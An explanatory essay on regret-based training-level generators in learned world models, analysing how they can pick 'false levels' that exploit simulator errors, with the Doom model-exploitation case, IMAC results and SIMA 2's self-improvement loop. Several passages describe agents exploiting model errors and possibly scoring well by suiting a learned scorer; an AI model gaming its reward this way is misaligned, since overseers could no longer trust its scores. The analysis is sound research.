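# Regret-seeking level generators in learned world models: when they find the model's errors instead of the agent's weaknesses

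## Background: training levels chosen by regret, and simulators learned from data

In reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning, an agent improves by trial and error on a numerical reward. Unsupervised environment design is a branch of reinforcement learning in which an algorithm picks the agent's training situations according to how the agent is currently doing. An agent trained in a single maze learns that maze, so developers who want it to cope with mazes in general have to supply many. The choice of mazes matters because random ones tend to lack structure, and ones built to defeat the agent are often impossible to solve.

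Most published work runs those situations in a hand-written simulator. A newer option is a world model, a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict what an environment does next. World models make mistakes, and an algorithm that searches for situations where the agent does badly may select situations where the model is wrong.

### Levels, returns and regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the field and gave it a formal framework in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They start from an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of walls or the forces on a robot's joints. A *level* is the environment with all those settings filled in, and θ denotes one choice of settings. For a maze, θ lists where the walls, the start and the goal are.

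A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into actions. In practice it is a neural network. Running in level θ, it collects a reward $r_t$ at each step t, and its *return* is the expected sum of those rewards, with later ones counting a little less:

$$V^{\theta}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The discount factor γ, usually just under 1, sets how much less. *Regret* is the gap between the best return anyone could get on the level and the return the agent gets:

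$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi) = V^{\theta}(\pi^*_{\theta}) - V^{\theta}(\pi)$$

Here $\pi^*_{\theta}$ is the best possible policy for that particular level.

Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, minus a small penalty for each step, and the shortest route yields a return of 0.9. The agent reaches the goal in half of its attempts, by a detour that yields 0.8, and gets 0 in the rest, so its average return is 0.4. The regret is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. If walls block every route to the goal, the agent's return and the best achievable return both drop to 0, so the regret is also 0.

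The bricked-up maze is the main reason for preferring regret to plain difficulty. If the *generator*, the process that proposes or selects levels, were rewarded for lowering the agent's return, it would select the impossible maze (return 0) over the instructive one (return 0.4), and the agent would learn nothing. Dennis and colleagues observed this with a simulated hopping robot, where the generator applied extra forces to the joints. They capped the generator's strength for the first 300 rounds of training. After they removed the cap, the return-minimising generator drove the agent's reward to zero and kept it there, while a regret-based generator left the task solvable.

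Selecting levels by regret also favours the easier levels among those the agent cannot yet solve. If the reward is larger for faster solutions, the best achievable return is higher in a short maze than in a long one, so failing the short maze produces more regret. As the agent masters the short mazes, their regret disappears and the search moves on to harder ones, which creates a curriculum without anyone having to define difficulty.

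The aim of training is a policy that satisfies the *minimax regret* objective:

$$\pi \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} \big[\, V^{\theta}(\pi^*_{\theta}) - V^{\theta}(\pi) \,\big]$$

The minimax regret rule selects the policy whose worst shortfall, over all levels, is as small as possible. Leonard Savage proposed it in decision theory for choices under ignorance. Dennis and colleagues match the other training methods to other decision rules. Random levels correspond to Laplace's principle of treating all cases as equally likely, and return-minimising generators correspond to Abraham Wald's maximin, which judges a choice only by its worst outcome.

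A theorem supports choosing minimax regret over both. Suppose every outcome is either a success or a failure, and the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread of rewards within either group. (The maze above meets this condition if even the slowest success gets a reward above 0.5.) Suppose also that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Then a minimax regret policy succeeds on all of those levels too. Some researchers hope minimax regret will curb goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

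The promise holds only at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side could improve its own score by changing strategy alone, and nothing guarantees that training reaches one. It also depends on what "possible" means. In a hand-written simulator, the code determines what is possible. If the code lets an agent through a gap, the gap is passable. The code also determines the best achievable return.

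### Three ways of finding high-regret levels

For a new level, $\pi^*_{\theta}$ is unknown, and finding it would mean solving each level separately. Practical methods therefore estimate regret, and they differ in how they estimate it and where the levels come from.

**PAIRED** (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), introduced by Dennis and colleagues, trains three networks together. The generator builds a maze by placing the agent's start, then the goal, then one wall block per step. Two agents then play several episodes in the maze. The protagonist is the agent the developers want, and the antagonist is a *reference policy*, whose return stands in for the best achievable return. Estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The generator and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its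 negative. A maze that neither agent can solve gives the generator no reward. On two hard, human-designed mazes that no agent had trained on, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents from return-minimising training reached it in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes never did. PAIRED's weak point is the antagonist. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) reports that in a car-racing game, the PAIRED generator settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the protagonist. The estimated regret there came from a quirk of comparing the two agents, not from an error in the simulator.

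**Prioritized Level Replay** (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) has no learned generator. It draws levels at random, keeps a list of those the agent has played, and replays the promising ones. A level's score is the average size of the agent's prediction errors on it. The agent estimates the return V(s) it expects from each state s, and its error at each step is $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. Large errors suggest the agent still has something to learn. Because scores go out of date as the agent changes, the chance of replaying a level depends on both its score ranking and the time since its last use: $P_{\text{replay}} = (1-\rho)P_S + \rho P_C$, where $P_S$ favours high scores, $P_C$ favours levels not used recently and ρ sets the balance. This improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games of Procgen, a standard benchmark with randomly built levels.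 Prediction error is not regret, so Jiang, Dennis and colleagues replaced it with scores that approximate regret more closely. They also used new random levels only for scoring, not for training. The agent trains on less data this way, but the minimax regret guarantee then holds at equilibrium, as it does for PAIRED.

**ACCEL** (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) keeps PLR's list but changes how new levels are made. Random search rarely produces an intricate maze, and does so even less often as mazes get bigger. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, instead make small edits, such as adding or removing a few blocks or moving the goal, to levels that already score high. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the level joins the list only if it scores high enough. Starting from empty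 rooms, repeated edits build up complicated mazes. The method assumes that small edits change regret only slightly, so most levels close to a high-regret level also have high regret. On mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, where an episode can run ten times longer than any in training, ACCEL agents succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 25% for PLR. Every other method in the comparison failed.

Two scores do most of the work in current versions of PLR and ACCEL. *Positive value loss* averages the prediction errors but counts only those where things went better than the agent expected. *Maximum Monte Carlo*, or MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level, $R_{\max}$, and subtracts what it currently expects, averaged over the T steps of an episode:

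$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\big)$$

Both scores rely on the agent's own value estimate V, which turns out to be a problem. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) took 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator, spread evenly from never solved to always solved, and compared the scores with learnability, a measure of how much the agent stands to learn from a level. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so it is highest on levels the agent solves half the time. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight one with success rate. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability, but was so noisy that it selected mastered levels for training alongside useful ones. Choosing levels by regret did work well in settings simple enough to compute true regret, so the weakness is in the estimates rather than in using regret.

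Estimated regret can also be above zero for impossible levels, even though their true regret is zero. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that positive value loss and MaxMC score unsolvable levels low but are biased towards levels the agent already solves. They devised a score that finds harder levels by using the value estimate to judge what the best policy could achieve, so an overoptimistic estimate can give an unsolvable level a high score. As a blunt remedy, they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. All of these findings come from hand-written simulators, in which only the estimate of regret could be wrong.

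### World models and imagined rollouts

A world model learns from recorded experience. Each record holds an observation, the action the agent took, the next observation, and usually the reward and whether the episode ended. Training adjusts the model until its predictions of what follows each action fit the records.

A *rollout* is the sequence of steps produced by running a policy. In an imagined rollout, the model replaces the environment. The rollout starts from a given state, often one from the recordings. The policy picks an action, and the model predicts the next state, the reward and the chance that the episode continues. The predicted state becomes the input for the next step, and the process repeats for a set number of steps. No real observation corrects the predictions along the way, so an early mistake carries over into later steps.

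Dreamer is the best-known line of agents that learn this way, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents its third generation, DreamerV3. The model compresses each observation into a small *latent state*, a set of numbers. One part of this state carries memory forward, and the model samples the other at random to allow for chance. The model predicts the next latent state directly, and separate outputs predict the reward and whether the episode continues. As *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) explains, the policy trains on sequences of latent states and never needs the pixels. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), a later variant, Dreamer's imagined rollouts start from states in the agent's stored real experience. Imagining rollouts in latent states takes little compute, which is much of the method's appeal.

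However, compression can discard details that matter, such as the few pixels that show the ball in a video game. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) raises this objection and introduces DIAMOND, an agent that trains inside a diffusion model. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in steps. DIAMOND's model generates the next frame of the game this way, given the previous frames and the action. On the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows only a small amount of real play, DIAMOND averaged 1.46 on a scale where a human scores 1, the best result at the time for an agent trained entirely within a world model.

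Genie-style video models differ mainly in their data. The 11-billion-parameter model in *Genie* (2024) learned from unlabelled internet videos, which contain no record of anyone's actions. It therefore infers a small set of *latent actions* that account for the change from one frame to the next, and predicts each new frame from the video so far and one of these actions. A user can start it from a text description, a photograph or a sketch and move around in the result. Every prompt is potentially a level, which makes these models attractive for environment design. However, unlabelled video also contains no rewards, which are needed to calculate return and therefore regret, so developers who want to train an agent in such a model must supply a reward separately.

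A world model may be frozen or updated during training. *TransDreamer* (2022) describes the usual Dreamer cycle: fit the model to stored experience, train the policy on imagined rollouts, run the policy in the real environment, and add the results to the store. If the policy has come to rely on an error in the model, it will probably fail in the real environment, and that failure enters the training data. A frozen model is not corrected in this way, so its errors remain open to exploitation for as long as training lasts. A policy can still learn difficult tasks in a frozen model. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recordings.

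### Model exploitation: the Doom experiment of 2018

*Model exploitation* occurs when an optimiser raises its score by taking advantage of the model's errors, using behaviour that would fail in the real environment. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) documented the classic case in a scenario from the video game Doom, where the agent must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The agent's score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

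They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a world model to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent dies. Inside that model they then trained a tiny controller, with 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible, and finally they put the controller in the real game. The model had a temperature setting that controls how much randomness goes into its predictions, and they repeated the experiment at five temperatures. The scores are averages, with standard deviations:

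| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was nearly perfect in the learned game but lasted 193 steps in the real one, fewer than the 210 steps that a policy pressing buttons at random lasted.

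Results of this kind have two different causes. At temperature 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so the controller had nothing to dodge and did not need to search for an error. In earlier trials, Ha and Schmidhuber had seen something closer to cheating, in which the agent found, through search, ways of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed. They attributed this to the policy reaching states unlike those in the training data, where the model's predictions are poor. They also note that the controller could read the model's internal memory, which made the weak spots easier to find.

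Adding randomness to the model's predictions helped, because a trick that depends on one precise wrong prediction stops working when predictions vary. At temperature 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the learned one. Too much randomness made the learned game too hard to learn from. The experiment covers one simple scenario and a very small model by today's standards, so it provides little evidence about how often a modern world model would fail in this way. It does show that a policy can score almost perfectly inside a model and still do no better than random button-pressing in the real game.

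### A second optimiser

In the Doom experiment, only one optimiser was exposed to the model's errors, and it adjusted only the controller's behaviour. People set the temperature, and the scenario never varied. Environment design adds a second optimiser, which chooses the agent's episodes. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes how, even in ordinary simulators, the agent learns from the chosen levels and its behaviour then determines which levels come next.

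The same methods can run inside a world model, as in *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), which uses Prioritized Level Replay. A level is then whatever specifies an imagined episode, such as a start state, a length or a prompt. The generator seeks levels with high *in-model regret*, which is the best achievable return minus the agent's return, both measured in the model. Developers care about *real regret*, the same difference measured in the real environment. When the two differ, the search can find a *false level*, whose high score comes from a model error rather than a weakness the agent would show in reality. The Doom controller could exploit only the errors it could reach from where an episode placed it. What changes when the optimiser that exploits the model's errors also chooses the levels?

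## Choosing what the generator controls inside a learned simulator

How much changes depends on what the designer lets the generator choose. In a hand-written simulator, the programmer has largely made this choice already by listing the settings that can vary. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) gives the size of a grid as an example.

A world model has no such list. Its weights encode walls, physics and rewards together, so the designer can't move a wall by editing one number. The designer has to either choose the model's inputs (a starting state, a sequence of actions and, in some models, a prompt) or alter its predictions. Each option keeps a different part of the imagined episode tied to real data, and false levels come from the parts that aren't.

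### Recorded start states with a chosen length

The narrowest useful generator chooses a starting moment from the recordings and the number of steps to simulate from it. The starting situation is real, so errors can enter only afterwards, through the model's predictions. In CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin, the model might erase an obstacle between frames, predict a reward where there is no coin, or end the episode while the character is still alive.

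A generator with this little control can still steer towards such errors. It can favour start states from parts of the game that the recordings barely cover, where predictions are poor. It can also choose longer episodes, which give mistakes more steps over which to accumulate.

A start state also fixes less of the level than θ does in a hand-written game. The CoinRun screen shows only the area around the character, so the model has to generate the terrain that scrolls into view, and two rollouts from the same start can pass through different landscapes. If the real game could have produced the generated terrain, the agent has gained a new level to practise on, which is the reason for using a world model. A level becomes a problem when its score depends on something the real game could never do. Rejecting every rollout that differs from the original recording would therefore discard many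 good levels, since the recording shows only one of the possible continuations.

### How Imagined Autocurricula selects its levels

*Imagined Autocurricula* (NeurIPS 2025) tested this option. Its method, IMAC, starts from recordings of five Procgen games: CoinRun, Ninja, Jumper, Maze and CaveFlyer. These games give a reward only at the end of an episode, and earlier methods that learn purely from recordings had done badly on them. For each game, the team collected one million steps of play from 200 levels. A third of the steps came from fully trained agents, a third from agents about half as good, and a third from random button presses.

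The world model is a diffusion model that closely follows DIAMOND. It takes the last four frames and actions and generates the next 64-by-64-pixel frame in five denoising steps. A separate network predicts the reward and whether the episode ends. The team trained both networks on the recordings and then froze them.

The reward network has ten output heads, each making its own prediction. When such heads disagree, the training data probably say little about the case at hand, so their disagreement can serve as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would reduce. *Imagined Autocurricula* describes these estimates as crucial for long imagined episodes. Yet the agent trains on the average of the ten predictions, and their disagreement does not enter the formula that selects levels. The ensemble also covers only rewards and endings. If the diffusion model draws a coin that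 should not be there, all ten heads see the coin and may well agree that reaching it earns a reward. (A later section deals with penalties for uncertainty.)

An IMAC level consists of a start state $s_0$ from the recordings and a length between 5 and 22 steps. Prioritized Level Replay chooses among these levels. Half the time it draws a new start state and a new length at random, and half the time it returns to a list of up to 2,500 stored levels, favouring those with high scores. The score is

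$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T} w_k\,\delta_k^{+}, \qquad w_k = 1 + \gamma\lambda + (\gamma\lambda)^2 + \dots + (\gamma\lambda)^k$$

where T is the length of the episode, $\delta_k^{+}$ is the agent's prediction error at step k with negative errors set to zero, as in positive value loss, and γλ is about 0.94 with IMAC's settings. The weight $w_k$ rises over the episode, so a late surprise counts for more than an early one.

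The score uses the agent's own value estimates and no reference policy. A reward that the model predicts by mistake can raise the score as easily as a real opportunity the agent overlooked, for reasons given in the next section.

The paper describes two ways of returning to a stored level. In the main text, the list holds the start state and the length, and the world model generates a new episode from them. In the pseudocode, the list holds the whole generated episode, and the agent trains on that stored copy. The difference matters for false levels because a diffusion model's output varies from run to run. A fluke such as a vanishing obstacle may not recur in a fresh rollout, but a stored copy preserves it. The pseudocode also never recalculates a stored episode's score, so a fluke with a high score stays on the list until enough higher-scoring episodes push it out. Anyone who builds on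 IMAC should probably follow the main text and rescore levels at each visit.

### Results in five games

After training entirely inside the world model, the agents played levels of the real games that were absent from the recordings. *Imagined Autocurricula* compares these agents with six methods that learn from the same recordings without a world model. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. CQL, IQL and BCQ estimate the value of actions while guarding against overestimates for actions missing from the recordings. BCT and Decision Transformer use transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next action from a stretch of play. The table gives average returns and standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds.

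| Method | CoinRun | Ninja | Jumper | Maze | CaveFlyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.31 ± 0.31 | 4.22 ± 0.21 | 3.92 ± 0.42 | 4.03 ± 0.29 | 3.12 ± 0.17 |
| CQL | 5.12 ± 0.22 | 3.29 ± 0.32 | 2.24 ± 0.31 | 1.82 ± 0.12 | 1.89 ± 0.27 |
| IQL | 4.96 ± 0.20 | 3.11 ± 0.31 | 2.35 ± 0.38 | 1.98 ± 0.17 | 1.45 ± 0.47 |
| BCQ | 4.33 ± 0.14 | 3.14 ± 0.26 | 2.29 ± 0.18 | 1.83 ± 0.14 | 2.21 ± 0.61 |
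| BCT | 5.11 ± 0.10 | 4.33 ± 0.28 | 3.72 ± 0.37 | 3.98 ± 0.19 | 2.76 ± 0.22 |
| Decision Transformer | 5.03 ± 0.18 | 4.03 ± 0.31 | 3.84 ± 0.24 | 4.32 ± 0.11 | 3.04 ± 0.32 |
| IMAC | 6.20 ± 0.14 | 5.15 ± 0.12 | 5.78 ± 0.21 | 5.41 ± 0.19 | 3.87 ± 0.22 |

IMAC scores highest in every game, beating the best alternative by about 17% on CoinRun, 19% on Ninja, 47% on Jumper, 25% on Maze and 24% on CaveFlyer. The paper's text gives 35% for Maze, even in the late September 2025 revision, but 5.41 against Decision Transformer's 4.32 is a gain of 25%. The 35% figure is closer to the lead over behaviour cloning. If the returns follow Procgen's usual scale, on which finishing a level earns 10 points, the IMAC agents finished a little over half of the Maze levels.

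Most of IMAC's advantage came from choosing which imagined episodes to train on. Two simpler methods use the same world model but don't select levels by score. One always imagines 15 steps, and the other draws a random length between 5 and 22. On Jumper, fixed lengths scored 3.71, random lengths 4.11 and IMAC 5.78. On Ninja, the scores were 3.78, 4.33 and 5.15. The world model achieved little without selection. Compared with the other methods in the table, agents trained with fixed lengths did worse on both games than agents that simply copied the recordings, and random lengths on Ninja only matched the best method that had no world model.

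This is direct evidence that a regret-style score can find useful levels inside a learned simulator. If most of the selected levels had been false, the agents should have done worse in the real games than agents trained on random levels. Some of the selected levels may still have been false, since nobody counted the false ones and the final return measures only the net effect.

Three runs per method are few, although the gaps to the nearest competitor are wide compared with the spread between runs. Each agent took about four days on one graphics card, which helps explain the small number. A bigger problem here is that the paper does not make clear whether each run had its own world model. If the three runs of a game shared one, they also shared its errors, and the standard deviations do not show how the agents would have done in a model with different errors. Someone repeating the experiment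 would learn more from three world models with one agent each than from three agents in the same model.

### The shift to longer episodes

During training on CoinRun, Prioritized Level Replay at first picked episodes about as long as those picked at random. After roughly 4 million of the 5 million training steps, it began to favour much longer ones, and for a while its returns fell relative to those of random selection. *Imagined Autocurricula* reads this as an emergent curriculum, in which tasks become longer and harder as the agent becomes ready for them. The project page, *Automatic Curriculum Learning Through Imagined Rollouts*, presents the same pattern as an agent that starts with short reactions and gradually learns to plan.

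That reading is plausible. These games give rewards only at the end, so an agent can learn more from long episodes once it is skilled enough to reach a goal 20 steps away.

Accumulating model error would also favour long episodes, because any drift that happens to look better than expected adds to the score. The fall in relative returns fits either explanation, since both harder levels and broken ones can lower an agent's return. The late timing does not distinguish between them either. The model is frozen, but its errors along the agent's path change as the agent changes. A better agent might reach situations missing from the recordings. It might equally come to resemble the experts who supplied a third of the data, which would make the model more accurate along its path.

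A third explanation, unrelated to difficulty or the model, is that the scoring formula is biased toward longer episodes. It counts each positive error once for its own step and again, at a discount, for every earlier step, and longer episodes have more earlier steps. If every step had the same positive error, a 22-step episode would score more than twice as high as a 5-step one. This bias would be present from the start of training, so it could amplify a change at 4 million steps but cannot explain one by itself. The pseudocode uses a plain average of the positive errors, which has no such bias, and the paper does not specify whether the formula or the pseudocode produced the results.

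The size of the shift is also unclear. According to an appendix, selected episodes became up to 2.4 times longer than random ones in some games. If random lengths fall evenly between 5 and 22 steps, they average 13.5, and even the maximum of 22 is only 1.6 times that. The 2.4 figure would make sense if many random episodes ended early, for example because the character died.

Neither the original nor the revised version of the paper separates these explanations, because neither measures how the model's error grows with rollout length. Procgen is ordinary software, so one could replay a selected episode's actions from the same start state in the real game and note the step at which the predicted rewards or frames depart from the real ones. (A mismatch in terrain that was off the screen at the start would not count as an error.) The paper also doesn't test a version of IMAC that selects start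 states by score but keeps the length at 15. If that version performed as well as the full method, the long episodes would have contributed little, whereas a clearly worse result would support the curriculum explanation.

The experiment showed that a shift towards episodes of at most 22 steps did not cancel the benefits of selection. This may not hold for a generator that can set episodes of several hundred steps. A designer who makes length part of the level should base the upper limit on the model's measured error and use a score that does not automatically rise with length.

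### Points in latent space

A generator that only chooses among recorded start states can't produce a combination of circumstances that was never recorded. In a Dreamer-style model, the designer can remove this limit by letting the generator write the latent state directly. The generator could blend the latent states of a wide gap and an approaching enemy, or slightly change the numbers in a state that already scores high, much as ACCEL edits mazes. IMAC does not test this option, so the arguments for and against it rest on how the models work.

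ACCEL can edit freely because every arrangement of wall blocks is a legal maze, even if some have no solution. In a learned simulator, not every combination of numbers is a valid latent state. The model learns to predict from the latent states that real observations produce, which are a small part of all the possible combinations. It still returns a prediction for the others, but no data have shaped that prediction. Dreamer's latent state also has two parts, one that carries memory forward and one that the model samples at each step. The two are consistent in recorded play, but a generator that sets them separately could combine a memory of a locked door with a current view of an open one. Training does not determine what the model should predict next from that combination.

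Levels of this kind are false from step 0, before any error can build up. They may be hard to spot by eye. Many latent models can decode a latent state into an image, but the decoder was trained on real images and tends to produce realistic ones, so an impossible state may look like an ordinary scene.

A generator working in latent space can also search far more efficiently. Because the world model is a neural network, the generator can calculate how a slight change to each number in the latent state would affect the score, then adjust all of them in the direction that raises it fastest. The controller in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment had far cruder means of search, yet they suspected that access to the model's internal memory helped it find weak spots. The generator's results, however, are harder to check against the real game. A game that supports saved positions can restart from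 a recorded moment, but if a latent state matches no recording, the designer has no saved position to load. For these reasons, a generator that makes small changes to recorded states seems a safer first step than one that writes latent states from scratch.

### Text and image prompts

Genie-style models accept much broader instructions. Genie 3, Google DeepMind's successor to the model described earlier, generates a world from a text description or initial frames, and the user moves through it in real time with keyboard and mouse. A level generator for such a model could write the prompts, and each prompt, such as "a steep, icy street at night", would define a level.

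A prompt leaves the model to fill in almost everything, including the layout of the street and how slippery the ice is. The model can still make familiar prediction errors. A door may lead to a different room on the second visit, or a character may walk through a parked car. Defining regret is a harder problem, because real regret requires a real environment in which to measure the agent's return. A photograph of an actual warehouse corresponds to such an environment, but an invented canyon doesn't, so no experiment can establish what the agent's regret there would be. A designer can check only whether the invented world obeys general regularities, such as solid objects staying solid, and whether training in it helps the agent in a real environment.

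In practice, a level consists of a prompt, a task and a way of scoring the task. Developers must supply the reward separately, and it is another source of error.

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) provides the most developed example of an agent in such worlds. The agent is a version of Google's Gemini model that the team trained further on recordings of people playing video games, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes. It sees the screen, receives instructions in ordinary language and outputs key presses and mouse movements. The team then placed it in photorealistic city and nature scenes generated by Genie 3, where it had done none of this training, and asked it to go to particular places.

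The agent performed well in these scenes, especially at navigation, but the team call this test qualitative, and it produced no success rate. They could count successes in two games that SIMA 2 had never encountered in training. It beat its predecessor by more than 10% in both ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, and a set of Minecraft tasks. This was possible partly because a program can check whether a Minecraft player has collected wood and can read the messages ASKA displays, whereas a generated video has no hidden game state to check.

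The same team also built a process that improves SIMA 2 without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes a task that the agent can probably achieve in its current situation, and SIMA 2 attempts it. Another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100 for completing the task without unnecessary actions, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

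In ASKA, scores on a fixed set of tasks rose over successive rounds until all of them passed 50, and some exceeded the scores of human players. This shows that the process can work, but progress was measured with the same kind of score that the agent trained on, so part of the rise could come from behaviour that suits the scorer. ASKA is ordinary software, so the world the agent acted in was at least consistent. SIMA Team also describe self-improvement in worlds generated by Genie 3, where learned models produce the scenery, the task and the score, and no code resolves inconsistencies among them.

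SIMA 2's task-setting model aims for achievable tasks. The team note that it can also use the agent's results to focus on weak skills, or on tasks where the agent is likely to make progress. Such a target is closer to learnability, the score that *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses to choose levels, than to regret. Because no part of this process selects levels by regret, we can't use SIMA 2 to estimate how often a regret-seeking generator would find false levels in Genie 3. A task setter that proposes plausible, achievable tasks will sometimes run into the model's errors, but a generator rewarded for high regret would be pushed towards them, and towards the scorer's errors too. Suppose the agent always fails a task and deserves a score of 20, but the scorer once awards 80 by mistake. If the regret estimate treated the best score so far as achievable,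 it would be 60, and the generator would keep returning to a task that may be impossible.

A designer with access to a Genie-style model could sensibly use SIMA 2's results as a starting point. A language model would propose worlds and tasks chosen for plausibility, and the designer would use regret only to select among them. The generator would then be limited to a list of proposals that people can inspect, rather than everything a prompt could express.

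### The transition dynamics

The widest option lets the generator change what happens when the agent acts, which is routine in hand-written simulators. When the PAIRED generator applied forces to the joints of a simulated robot, the physics code calculated how the whole body would move. Training under varied physics is useful because a robot's joints wear and floors differ in grip.

A world model has no setting for friction or weight, so the designer has to create one. The simplest method multiplies the model's predicted change of state by some factor, so that the same push moves the robot more or less. A more careful method gives the model an extra input that describes the physical conditions, which works if the recordings come from robots with different weights or floors with different grip. A third method trains several models on the same recordings and lets the generator choose which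 one makes each prediction.

Each method produces its own kind of false level. Multiplying the predicted change can make a robot's position and speed inconsistent, because a real change in weight would affect the two differently. The extra input is reliable only within the range of conditions in the recordings, and optimizing for high scores tends to push the generator outside that range. With several models, the predictions agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce, so the generator's choice matters mainly where no one knows which model is right. It can pick the prediction that creates the most regret at each step, and the resulting episode might not match any single model from beginning to end.

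Researchers have trained agents in world models with altered dynamics, though apparently without a generator that seeks regret. *Imagined Autocurricula* cites 2021 work by Philip Ball and colleagues, which aimed to prepare agents for changed dynamics using recordings of a single environment, and classes it as random variation rather than a curriculum. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes random sampling as environment design in which the teacher values all levels equally. Random changes to the dynamics will include some impossible ones, in proportion to how common they are. A generator that maximises regret will select these whenever they score higher, so the success of random variation does not mean that such a generator will also succeed.

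A level usually counts as false when the model departs from what the real environment would do. Altering the dynamics also removes this standard, because the departure is then deliberate. Suppose all the recordings come from one robot. One change to the model's predictions corresponds to a heavier leg, and another lets the foot sink through the floor for a single step. An engineer could build the robot with the heavier leg and measure the agent's real regret on it, but nobody could build the other. Inside the model, both are just adjustments to the next predicted state, and the recordings can't be used to distinguish them because they contain neither.

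The designer has to supply the missing distinction by listing the physical changes that count, such as weight, grip or motor delay, and collecting at least some data on each. The generator then controls a few parameters that people understand, as it would in a hand-written simulator. The model may still predict their effects wrongly, but an engineer can check the predictions by reproducing the conditions the generator chose.

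## How a model error raises the regret score

A false level tends to enter training only if the model's error raises the level's regret score, whichever part of an imagined episode the generator controls. Many errors don't raise it. For example, drawing the sky in the wrong colour doesn't change any returns, and adding the same bonus to every episode doesn't change regret. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the danger, which depends on whether the error changes the agent's return or the best achievable return.

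### The gap between in-model and real regret

Let V stand for a return in the real environment and $\hat V$ for the same return in the model. On a level θ, the two kinds of regret are

$$R(\theta) = V^{\theta}(\pi^*_{\theta}) - V^{\theta}(\pi), \qquad \hat R(\theta) = \hat V^{\theta}(\hat\pi^*_{\theta}) - \hat V^{\theta}(\pi)$$

The agent π is the same in both. The best policies may differ, since $\hat\pi^*_{\theta}$ is whatever works best in the model, which might be to walk through a wall that sometimes vanishes. Subtracting one from the other and regrouping the terms gives

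$$\hat R(\theta) - R(\theta) = \big[\hat V^{\theta}(\hat\pi^*_{\theta}) - V^{\theta}(\pi^*_{\theta})\big] - \big[\hat V^{\theta}(\pi) - V^{\theta}(\pi)\big]$$

In-model regret equals real regret plus the amount by which the model overestimates the best achievable return, minus the amount by which it overestimates the agent's return. This holds exactly, however large the errors are. But the level must exist in both the model and the real environment, so the identity doesn't apply to a canyon that exists only in the model.

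Take the maze from the background section, where the best return is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.4, because it succeeds half the time by a detour worth 0.8. Each return can be wrong in either direction, which gives four cases:

| What the model gets wrong | Best return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the real maze) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A reward of 0.3 appears on the shortest route, which the agent never takes | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
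| The detour closes and the shortest route stays open | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The hazard that stops the agent half the time disappears | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A wall closes every route | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The phantom reward and the closed detour both raise the maze's rank on the generator's list. When the model omits the hazard, it almost completely hides a real weakness in the agent. The closed maze is solvable but looks unsolvable in the model, which understates the best return by 0.9 and the agent's by 0.4. Regret therefore falls from 0.5 to 0, and the generator drops the level. Reviewing the selected levels won't reveal the error, because the dropped level isn't among them. Training on random levels doesn't fully repair the loss either, since the agent can't learn to solve a maze that is closed inside the model.

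Model errors can raise the regret score even when they average zero, because the best achievable return is a maximum, and overestimates raise a maximum more than underestimates lower it. Suppose a level offers ten routes, each with a real return of 0.5, and the model's estimate for each route has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The best of the ten will appear to return about 0.65. An agent that has settled on one route, for reasons unrelated to these errors, will still appear to earn 0.5 on average. In-model regret is then about 0.15 on a level where real regret is zero.

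### Selection and rare errors

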